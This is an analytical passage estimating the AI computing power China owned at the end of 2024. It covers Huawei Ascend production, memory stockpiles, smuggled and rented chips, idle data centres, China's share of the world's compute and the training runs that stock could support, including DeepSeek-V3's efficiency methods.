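Estimates of how many finished Ascend chips Huawei made in 2024 differ by more than a factor of two. The lowest, from the *Financial Times* in February 2025, was 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs. In 2026, Epoch AI also cited the Chinese technology news site 36kr, the brokerage Bernstein and SemiAnalysis, whose estimates were all at least 400,000. The figures below count a 910B as 0.35 H100e and a 910C as 0.77 H100e, except in the last row, which is Epoch AI's own result.

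| Source | 910Bs | 910Cs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 200,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| 36kr | 400,000 | – | 140,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | – | 158,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 196,000 |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 | 50,000 | 180,000 |

Patel and colleagues of SemiAnalysis later gave a total of 507,000 Ascends for the year. This is probably the same estimate as the firm's two figures in the table, which add up to nearly that number.

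Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 130,000 to 240,000 H100e, which effectively excludes the *Financial Times*'s figure. The interval may be too narrow, because Epoch AI built its estimate from the other analysts' totals and has no production data of its own. The number of 910Cs is especially uncertain. They account for about 40,000 H100e, more than a fifth of the total, but only SemiAnalysis gave a number for them, and Reuters reported in late November that Huawei had not yet started mass-producing them.

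The figure may be low because the *Financial Times*'s sources were counting only chips with dies from SMIC. Epoch AI suggests the same explanation for a similarly low estimate for 2025, when the US Commerce Department said Huawei would make just 200,000 Ascends. In the worked example above, a twentieth of SMIC's capacity at a 20% yield would give 192,000 dies. The number of wafers in that example is invented, but the result shows that 200,000 is a plausible output for SMIC alone.

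Figures for 2025 also support the higher estimates. The *Financial Times* reported that Huawei planned to make 400,000 Ascends that year, while Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected 805,000. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. This close match is some reason to trust SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2024, though IDC and SemiAnalysis may have talked to the same people in the industry.

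### Dies and memory in storage

Counting every Taiwanese die would greatly overstate China's computing power at the end of 2024. The 450,000 finished chips in Epoch AI's estimate contain 500,000 dies. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have used about 670,000 dies. Even if all of those had come from TSMC, around 2.2 million of the 2.9 million TSMC dies would have been left at the end of the year, ignoring any that Huawei used in 2023.

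Those dies could eventually become about 825,000 910Cs, or roughly 640,000 H100e, which is more than the 361,000 H100e of Nvidia chips that Chinese customers had bought legally by then. But no lab could train on Huawei's dies in December 2024, because Huawei still had to package them, attach memory, and build and deliver servers. That work took most of the next two years.

Huawei also had to stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because China could barely make it. CSIS's sources said that Huawei had gathered at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. Patel and colleagues estimated that a total of 13 million stacks reached China, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped about 7 million of these stacks in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

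More than half of the memory therefore arrived too late to be in a working chip by the end of the year. The chips Huawei did finish in 2024 needed only about 2 million stacks, or 2.7 million allowing for packaging losses. Memory evidently did not limit production, and dies were not scarce either. The limit may have been packaging, or the speed at which Huawei could turn parts from several suppliers into reliable servers, but the public evidence is not enough to establish the cause.

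Memory became the tighter constraint later, as the stockpile ran down. Patel and colleagues noted that in 2025 trade talks China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. They favour stricter controls and have an interest in finding a bottleneck, but China's request is good evidence that it was short of HBM.

### Training on Ascends

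The figure of 180,000 H100e is based on the chips' rated performance, which few customers could get near in 2024, particularly in training. Nvidia's customers write their programs with CUDA, a set of software tools that Nvidia and its users have improved for well over a decade. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was first released in 2018. A lab that switches to it has to rewrite and test much of the code it relies on.

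The *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that even Huawei's employees found the software "difficult and unstable to use" and prone to crashing. Crashes disrupt training more than inference. If one server fails during inference, the others can keep answering users, but one failure in a training run can halt thousands of chips. A Chinese chip investor told the newspaper that the main difficulty had shifted from getting chips to making them work together in a cluster.

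DeepSeek knew how to program chips at an unusually low level, so it was as well placed as any Chinese lab to overcome these problems. According to CSIS's sources, it tested the Ascends and CANN, concluded that they would need years to become a real alternative, and considered the 910C unattractive for training but useful for inference. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

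Google's experience suggests that the delay was not due only to Huawei's competence. CSIS notes that Google, even with its money and engineers, took two to three years to benefit from moving its AI work from Nvidia chips to chips it had designed itself.

Few of China's leading models can have been trained on Ascends by the end of 2024, though the total number trained on them is hard to count. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, and Tencent had stockpiled H800s for Hunyuan. As late as September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek, Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot still trained mainly on Nvidia chips, and that ByteDance had trained its Seed models on an American company's cloud in the United States. The Ascend software was presumably worse a year earlier.

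Government pressure helped sell Ascends, and buyers included state companies such as China Mobile, whose tenders ChinaTalk describes. But many of the chips they bought were underused, as Allen testified. For inference, it seems fair to reduce the rated total by about a fifth, to about 140,000 H100e, in line with the 910C's reported performance. The Ascends were much less useful for training a frontier model in 2024, though they could free Nvidia chips for training by handling some inference.

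### Cambricon and other Chinese makers

Production at Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer and Huawei's nearest listed rival, rose by 409.84% to 127,673 units in 2025, according to its annual report. That implies about 25,000 units in 2024 (127,673 ÷ 5.0984). Epoch AI treats these as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip, and rates each at 0.26 H100e. Their combined computing power would be about 6,500 H100e, less than 4% of Huawei's total.

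The production figure covers all of Cambricon's products, including small chips for devices outside data centres, so it is a weak basis for the estimate on its own. But analysts independently estimated that Cambricon shipped 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s. A single customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of Cambricon's revenue that year, which fits separate reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the chips. At roughly $6,400 each, they cost about half as much as an H20 and had nearly twice its arithmetic speed, but buyers had to adapt to unfamiliar software. SMIC made them on the same generation of equipment as Huawei's Ascend chips, so Cambricon and Huawei were competing for the same scarce capacity.

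Other Chinese makers probably added more than Cambricon did. DIGITIMES, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in February 2025 that Huawei accounted for over 75% of China's AI chip production. If that share applied to computing power in 2024, all the others together would have made at most 60,000 H100e. They grew quickly afterwards, so figures for 2025 are a poor guide to 2024. In 2025 Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards delivered in China, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Huawei made about half of the Chinese cards, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head made 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin made 116,000 each.

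### Output since 2024

Huawei's production rose to about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Most were 910Cs, so total computing power grew faster than the number of chips, to about 530,000 H100e. SMIC also expanded. CSIS's sources said two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment legally by promising to make only older kinds of chip, then sold it to SMIC in a deal negotiated at the end of 2024. SMIC hoped the equipment would help it reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025.

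More wafers could not make up for a shortage of memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 because Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is much higher, at about 1.5 million chips, because Huawei found other sources of memory and designed a chip that does not use HBM.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
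|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The 2024 stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still had memory bought in 2024 at the end of 2025. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. Production through 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including packaging losses, leaving enough for some 280,000 910Cs. Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000 in the stockpile figure. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but its total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.1 million AI chips from all Chinese makers in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei.

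The Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C it follows, with about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. It has two computing dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of 665 each. On the simple defect model used earlier, the smaller dies would raise SMIC's yield from about 18% to 35%. McGuire sees the slower design as a sign that SMIC had struggled to make the 910C in quantity. One would also expect such a change from a company that had relied on dies from Taiwan and was running out of them.

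Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will amount to about 880,000 H100e, nearly five times its 2024 output. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total for the same year, when Nvidia is on course to sell 5.9 million chips equivalent to 23 million H100e. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to stay around 1% through 2028.

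## China's total at the end of 2024 compared with the United States

At the end of 2024, Chinese companies owned AI chips with the combined arithmetic speed of about 540,000 H100s. Counting smuggled chips, the total was between 640,000 and 700,000. Either way, China had roughly 8–10% of the world's stock, less than Google had in chips of its own design.

### Adding up the chips

Epoch AI tracks the AI chips Chinese companies own over time, but it leaves out the A100s they bought before 2022. The table therefore combines Epoch AI's quarterly figures for the A800, H800, H20 and Ascend with ChinaTalk's figure for the A100. The last column gives a second estimate based only on information public by 31 December 2024. The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

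| Chips | H100e, from later data | Range | H100e, from what was public in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 62,000 | 42,000–83,000 | 70,000 |
| A800 | 38,000 | 29,000–50,000 | 150,000, with the H800 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 94,000–144,000 | in the row above |
| H20 | 144,000 | 111,000–187,000 | 144,000 |
| Huawei Ascend | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 | 105,000 |
| Total without smuggling | 541,000 | 475,000–625,000 | 469,000 |
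| Smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 or 159,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 80,000 |
| Total with smuggling | 644,000 or 700,000 | 530,000–1,150,000 | 549,000 |

One smuggling figure comes from Grunewald and Fist, and the other from Epoch AI. The A100 range comes from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of A100s before the 2022 controls. If ChinaTalk's figure corresponds to 15%, then 10% is 42,000 H100e and 20% is 83,000 H100e.

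The range for the total without smuggling assumes that the errors in the five rows are independent, so some cancel out. They are not entirely independent, because a wrong price for Nvidia's chips would affect several rows. If every row were wrong in the same direction, the range would be 406,000 to 704,000.

Smuggling adds far more uncertainty to the total than anything else in the table. It accounts for more than nine tenths of the variance on the upper side, with either of the two estimates, and about two thirds on the lower side. Better data on the A100 would barely change the overall range.

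Huawei's output is the next largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI has also used a figure of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs for 2024, half the number in its later data. With that figure and no 910Cs, the total excluding smuggled chips would fall to 431,000.

The table leaves out the smaller Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk's cumulative totals for Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin extend into 2026, so subtracting the two firms' reported 2025 shipments leaves at most about 42,000 H100e for earlier years. Adding these and Cambricon's 6,500 H100e would raise the total without smuggled chips by about 9%. Excluding chips that had failed or had not been installed would lower it.

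### What an analyst could have added up in December 2024

Most of the last column comes from Nvidia's accounts. The only source for the A100 was the company's August 2022 warning about $400 million in sales, which implied about 33,000 chips a quarter. China would have bought 150,000 A100s if purchases had risen steadily from zero to that level over nine quarters, and 300,000 if they had stayed at that level throughout. The middle of that range is about 70,000 H100e.

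For the A800 and H800, Nvidia's accounts imply about $5.7 billion of Chinese data-centre revenue in the nine months to October 2023. Subtracting a tenth for networking leaves $5.1 billion. With that, customers could have bought 135,000 H100e if they had spent it all on A800s, or 171,000 if they had spent it all on H800s. The H20 figure, about 960,000 chips, is what an analyst could have estimated from Nvidia's Chinese revenue.

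In November 2024, the Chinese magazine *Caijing* estimated how many AI chips China had added that year. According to ChinaTalk, *Caijing* gave what it called a cautious count of 700,000 H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips. The magazine also reported a higher count from SemiAnalysis, of more than a million H20s and 550,000 Chinese-made chips, but said most people in the Chinese industry did not believe it.

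*Caijing*'s figure of 300,000 Huawei chips equals 105,000 H100e, at 0.35 H100e per chip. Epoch AI's later figure of 450,000 chips is closer to the count that the insiders rejected, but Epoch AI drew partly on SemiAnalysis for it.

Without smuggling, the 2024 estimate is 13% below the later one, and Huawei accounts for nearly all of the difference. Using both of *Caijing*'s cautious numbers would have given 430,000 H100e, and using both of SemiAnalysis's would have given about 563,000. The lower of these is only a fifth below the later total.

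Smuggling was much harder to judge. The 80,000 in the table assumes about 100,000 smuggled chips, a third of them A100s. An analyst might have reached that estimate by multiplying the number of vendors by their likely sales. Someone who counted only the three large deals that reporters had described would have added 9,200, for a total of 478,000, which is between a quarter and a third below the later totals.

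An American reader would also have had to look in unfamiliar sources. *Caijing*'s article was in Chinese, and ChinaTalk summarised it in English only after DeepSeek had made headlines in early 2025. Epoch AI's count of the leading owners' computing capacity left out Huawei's chips. It covered only Nvidia's and Google's, because Epoch AI assumed these made up the great majority of AI hardware.

### China's share of the world's chips

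Epoch AI's sales data add up to 6.88 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2024. China's share was therefore 7.9% without smuggled chips and 9.4% or 10.2% with them. The smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded them as sales to customers elsewhere.

The world total omits some older chips because Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google and in 2024 for everyone else. The Chinese total, however, includes A100s bought since 2020. If Chinese customers bought 15% of A100s before the controls, Nvidia must have sold about 1.3 million worldwide, but the data include only 590,000. The missing A100s would add about 230,000 H100e to the world total.

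An error in the other direction came from Epoch AI's estimate, at first, that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, which lowers the world total for 2024 by at least 135,000 H100e. Neither of these changes would move China's share by as much as half a percentage point.

The share also depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests a lag of about a quarter between sale and use. Leaving out chips sold in the last quarter of 2024 cuts the world total to 5.0 million H100e and China's total, excluding smuggled chips, to 447,000. This raises China's share to 9%, because sales were growing faster outside China and a larger fraction of the chips sold there was not yet installed.

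The American share of the remainder is harder to determine exactly, but a minimum can be estimated. Excluding its models for China, Nvidia had sold about 4.4 million H100e by the end of 2024. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which suggests that these five American companies bought about 2.2 million H100e.

Google's own chips, called TPUs, add 935,000 H100e. Amazon's chips add at least 240,000, and the AMD chips that Omdia attributes to Meta and Microsoft add about 340,000. This brings the total to 3.7 million H100e, nearly seven times what all Chinese companies owned excluding smuggled chips, and over five times the higher total that includes them.

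Individual American companies had access to computing power equal to a large share of China's total. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, ended the year with 250,000 of them. Nearly all were H100s or H200s, so it had close to half of China's total excluding smuggled chips. OpenAI disclosed that it was using data centres with 0.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI converts to about 400,000 H100e. OpenAI was thus renting the equivalent of about three quarters of the same Chinese total.

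The difference was much smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users. Excluding smuggled chips, China's stock had as much bandwidth as 1.7 million H100s, and H20s provided two thirds of it. Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s to the rest of the world. Counting the H200s as H100s, China's stock had 15% of those chips' arithmetic speed and nearly half of their bandwidth.

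### Why other published shares differ

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China a much larger share, 15%, and the United States 75%. These are shares of the combined performance of the 500 systems in its data set, all built since 2019. According to Epoch AI, the data set covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. It assigns each system to the country where it is located, regardless of who owns or rents it.

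Chip sales up to the same date imply that China had about 7.6% of the world's computing power, excluding smuggled chips. If that is right, the data set probably covers 1.5 to 2 times as large a fraction of China's computing power as of the world's. The 15% figure is nevertheless commonly cited as China's national share. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reported that China held roughly 15% of global AI compute and the United States about 70%, but did not mention the data set's limited coverage. Tao also cited the think tank RAND's view that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be tenfold.

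Epoch AI's more recent estimate, from April 2026, is much lower, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It excludes smuggled and rented chips, so it should be compared with the 7.9% for the end of 2024. Extending the calculation behind that 7.9% through 2025 gives China 1.15 million H100e out of about 20 million, or 5.7%, so the two methods roughly agree.

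ChinaTalk's share of more than an eighth is higher because it includes rented chips. Epoch AI assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the same 20 million. Without the 1.03 million it attributes to renting, China's share would be about 9%. A companion ChinaTalk article also reached roughly 2.8 million by working backwards from the computing that Chinese models needed for training and use.

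Official Chinese statistics provide a separate rough check. Tao reported that China had 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025, according to figures from a Chinese industry conference. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers. An H100 does about 990 trillion such operations per second, so 788 exaflops equals about 796,000 H100s. Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's figures add up to about 882,000 H100e by that date, excluding smuggled chips.

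The agreement is encouraging but may be partly coincidental, since it isn't clear which chips the official figure includes. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, about 50% more than the 1,037 that the research firm IDC had projected.

### China's share from 2023 to 2026

Chinese companies owned two and a half times as much AI computing power at the end of 2024 as at the start, not counting smuggled chips. The world's stock more than quadrupled over the same period, so China's share fell.

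| End of year | China without smuggling (H100e) | World (H100e) | China's share | Share with smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 217,000 | 1.57 million | 13.8% | about the same |
| 2024 | 541,000 | 6.88 million | 7.9% | 9.4–10.2% |
| 2025 | 1.15 million | about 20 million | 5.7% | 8.0–9.1% |

The share for 2023 is too high because the world total leaves out some chips, which matters more when the total is small. Adding the missing A100s lowers the share to about 12%, and adding other makers' early chips would lower it a little further. Even with these corrections, the share clearly fell in 2024. Chinese companies got about 6% of all the computing power sold that year through legal purchases and Huawei's production, or 8–9% including smuggling.

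Smuggled chips make the later fall much less certain. The upper figure for each year uses Epoch AI's estimates, which imply a fall of only one point in 2025, well within the margin of error.

In 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main supplier of new computing power after the United States restricted the H20. Chinese authorities also began to require government-supported data centres to use only domestic chips, and Tao reported that this included replacing foreign chips in projects already under way.

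Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Chinese companies gained nothing else that year, their share of the world's AI computing power would fall below 5%. Nvidia's H200 chips could keep that share higher. The United States licensed some sales of them to China, though Nvidia had shipped none by January 2026. In March, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia would restart production for Chinese customers now that Chinese regulators had approved, according to the Institute for Progress. McGuire points out that an H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as an H20. A million H200s would add about two percentage points to China's share.

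### Chips rented abroad

None of the totals for 2024 counts chips that Chinese companies legally rented abroad, which could include the H100s that Nvidia was not allowed to sell them. No one outside the cloud companies could say how many chips were rented this way. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their customers, but it had not taken effect two years later. ChinaTalk then asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say.

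ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million H100e therefore comes from a simulation. It assigned a range to each known project, including clusters that Tencent and Alibaba had built in Southeast Asia. The largest unknown was a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, where Oracle supplies ByteDance. ChinaTalk then used tender documents and press reports to add ranges for data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and multiplied the result by a factor, chosen largely by judgement, to allow for undiscovered deals.

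That figure is for 2026, when it was about 5% of the world's stock. The same share at the end of 2024 would have been about 350,000 H100e, enough to raise China's total to between 13% and 15% of the world's. The real amount was probably a good deal lower. ChinaTalk attributes much of its total to leading-edge chips in Southeast Asia, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation had only begun to ship in late 2024.

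Omdia estimated that Oracle bought 125,000 Hopper chips in 2024. Oracle shared its chips among several customers, including xAI, which trained Grok 2 on them, so ByteDance could have had only part of that supply.

An estimate that left out rented chips would have understated what the richest Chinese labs could use, but an outsider in December 2024 could only have guessed at a number for them.

### Idle data centres

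Many of the chips in China were barely used. Reports of idle computing centres had appeared since early 2024, and by September renting an Nvidia AI chip from a cloud company cost less in China than in the United States, even though China was supposedly short of chips.

In November, *Caijing* and the technology site TMTPost both tried to explain it. TMTPost estimated that Chinese AI computing centres had offered 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of the year and that customers had used 560 million of them, about a third. That is equivalent to 390,000 chips being available around the clock for six months, with 130,000 of them in use.

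This doesn't mean that two thirds of China's computing power was wasted. TMTPost's figures probably cover less than half of the about one million AI chips of the kinds in the table that China had bought or made by mid-2024. Some idleness is also normal. According to the same article, a reasonable utilization rate is 40–60% for a public cloud service and 25–40% for a government one.

*Caijing* found the problem worst at centres belonging to state telecom companies and local governments. China Mobile and China Telecom planned to invest 84.5 billion yuan in computing in 2024, and local governments and state firms had announced projects worth at least 27.5 billion by October. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were together on course for about 130 billion yuan of capital spending. State firms and local governments therefore accounted for nearly half of the disclosed total, though their share would be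 smaller if ByteDance and Huawei, which are unlisted, published their spending.

The state buyers also relied more on Chinese chips. China Mobile alone put out tenders for more than 9,200 Ascend servers, which would hold about 37,000 to 74,000 chips. *Caijing* called such chips usable but not yet good to use. The idle capacity was therefore probably concentrated among the Huawei chips in the table, which were already the least useful for training.

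Weak demand was another cause. In 2023 dozens of Chinese companies had rushed to build their own large models, and some paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's list price for chips. A year later many had given up. TMTPost wrote that only about a tenth of the 188 models Chinese regulators had approved by October 2024 were still in training, although ChinaTalk warned that the article gave no source.

Cloud companies and telecom operators told *Caijing* that they had enough computing power for the short term but not for the long term. Use of trained models was growing fast. Baidu's models processed a trillion tokens a day in August, up from 250 billion in May. Some engineers expected the surplus to disappear by the middle of 2025.

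### Scattered stocks

Most of the idle chips would have been little help to a lab such as DeepSeek, whose founder complained of a shortage that year. Speculators had bought chips and put them in whatever data centre had room, often without the network equipment or engineers to make them work together. Some local governments tried to persuade cloud companies to rent their unused machines, and one industry insider said, "We didn't even know there were so many GPUs in the country."

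An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, distinguished real clusters of 10,000 chips from two kinds that were clusters mainly in name, though all three add equally to a count of chips. In what An called fake clusters, a company owned 10,000 chips but kept a few hundred or a few thousand in each of several cities. In pseudo-clusters, the chips were in one building but worked on separate models because the owner could not run them as a single machine.

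By late 2024 the Chinese government was trying to limit the waste. Its planning agency had stopped approving electricity quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for those that used Huawei chips in one of eight designated regions. Some local governments began to require builders to operate a centre for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from it. These measures could improve future construction, but the chips that buyers had already scattered remained so.

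## What that computing power allowed a Chinese lab to train

By the end of 2024, a Chinese company with 10,000 H800s could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, in about two months. The largest American training runs then needed roughly 15 times as much computation. A Chinese lab would have had to put most of the country's H800s in one place to finish a run that large in three months.

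### How much computing a cluster can do

Four numbers determine the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

The result is a number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's calculations. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, for one another or for repairs.

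An H800 can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, which is half its 8-bit speed. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 trillion trillion. For 10,000 H800s at 40% utilisation:

- 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second
- 2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5.3 million seconds, or 61 days

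The same method gives the other rows of this table, except that DeepSeek reported the chips and hours for V3 itself.

| Run | Chips | Utilisation | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scale on H800s | 10,000 | 40% | 61 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 scale on H20s | 67,000 | 40% | 61 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 on H800s (main stage) | 2,048 | about 35% | 54 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Frontier scale on H100s | 100,000 | 40% | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

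Utilisation of 40% is optimistic for H800s. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for two Chinese labs, partly because of the chip's slow links. The GPT-4-scale run would take 70 days at 35% and 164 days at 15%. Even the slower run is feasible. Chinese customers had bought about 116,000 H800s, enough in theory for nearly 70 such runs a year at 40% utilisation.

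An H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's arithmetic speed, so the same run would take about 67,000 H20s instead of 10,000 H800s. At the prices of the time, the H20s would have cost about $800 million and the H800s about $300 million. ByteDance and Tencent each bought far more than 67,000 H20s in 2024, but they also needed them to serve users. The number required might be somewhat lower, because the H20 has fast links and slow arithmetic and so should spend less of its time waiting for other chips. On the other hand, a cluster that large has many more parts that can fail.

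DeepSeek-V3's total can also be calculated from the model's size and training data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion weights used for each token. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's total. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours in all, including 2.664 million for this main stage of training. Dividing the FLOP total by the main-stage chip-hours gives 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. The reported chip use is therefore consistent with the reported model, and a larger hidden cluster isn't needed to explain this run.

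The training run in the last row, at 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have been close to the frontier around the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. To complete the run in the last row in 90 days, a Chinese lab would have needed 86% of all the H800s in China, or 668,000 H20s, which is more than two thirds of the H20s sold in 2024.

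A lab with fewer chips can train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, partly because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. A lab could do the frontier-scale run in nine months with about 33,000 H100s, but it would need two and a half years with 10,000 H800s.

### What else needed the chips

These cases cover only the final training run, which is a small part of a lab's computing. Before that run, researchers test designs on smaller models, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares over roughly the following year were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Both are Chinese labs that disclosed their spending when they went public.

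DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. If the final run was between a tenth and a quarter of the whole, as at the other three labs, the full programme would have cost about $25–58 million in chip time, enough to keep between 1,400 and 3,300 H800s busy for a year. The headline figure therefore greatly understates the cost of the whole effort, but the research behind V3 still didn't require a vast number of chips. V3 also benefited from a smooth training run, as DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat work.

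The same shares make a frontier programme look much harder. If the final run takes 100,000 H100s for 90 days, the whole programme needs between 109,000 and 257,000 H100s for a year. Even the low end would take nearly all the H800s in China. The conversion is rough because the shares come from only three companies, but it suggests that a lab able to borrow enough chips for one big run could still lack the chips for the experiments needed to plan it.

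Serving users and reinforcement learning also take chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that labs spend most of their reinforcement learning compute on generating the attempts that the model learns from. Generating text depends heavily on memory speed, so Chinese labs could do some of this work on H20s and keep their H800s for the main training run.

### How DeepSeek made its chips go further

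V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Its weights are divided into groups called experts, and a small network chooses eight specialised experts for each token. A model of the same size that used every weight would have taken 18 times as much computing to train on the same text. The true saving is smaller, because a model that uses all its weights can perform as well as V3 with far fewer weights.

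DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers. But rounding errors build up over thousands of additions. In one of DeepSeek's tests they reached nearly 2%, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 additions and scaled numbers in small groups so that one extreme value would not distort the rest. In trials on two smaller models, the error measure that training is meant to reduce stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

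The third problem was the slow links between servers. A token's experts can be on different servers, and the connections between DeepSeek's servers carried less than a third as much data as those within a server. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek's engineers allowed each token to go to at most four servers, sent it to each server only once, and then passed it on over the faster internal links. They also arranged the work so that chips calculated on one batch while exchanging the results of another. Handling the communication took up 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, so DeepSeek still lost about 15% of its arithmetic capacity to the slow links.

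Even with this work, each chip ran at only 17% of its peak 8-bit speed. That is slightly slower than a 16-bit run at 40% utilisation, so DeepSeek's engineering seems to have mostly made up for the H800's limitations.

American labs could use most of the same methods. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. They predicted in January 2025 that Western labs would almost immediately copy any improvement DeepSeek published.

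### Reaching a level and keeping pace

Better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability every year. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that it falls by a factor of four a year, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, has suggested a factor of ten. DeepSeek released V3 about 21 months after GPT-4 came out. At a factor of four a year, matching GPT-4 by then should have taken about one-eleventh of the computing OpenAI had used. V3 took about one-sixth but was a better model. The result was excellent, but roughly in line with the existing trend.

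Export controls can delay a lab with this kind of goal but probably can't stop it. A lab that never buys another chip will eventually be able to train a model as good as GPT-4, because the computing power required keeps falling.

Keeping pace with the frontier is different, because the leaders also benefit from better methods and keep adding chips. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A lab that starts with a tenth of the leader's computing power must increase it fivefold a year to stay at a tenth. If it only doubles its computing power each year, it will have less than a sixtieth of the leader's after two years, even though its models will have become much better.

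By the end of 2024, China was falling behind in the amount of compute used to train its largest models. Epoch AI compared the Chinese and non-Chinese models with the most training compute, using data up to 7 January 2025. Since late 2021, training compute had grown by 2.9 times a year for the Chinese models and 4.8 times for the others, so the gap widened by about two thirds each year. At their own rate of growth, the Chinese models would have needed about two years to reach the level the others had already reached, which implies a gap of about eight times. The data set may be missing some Chinese models, and a different way of fitting the trend gives a Chinese growth rate of 3.5 times a year and a delay of a year and a half.

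### Turning a gap into years

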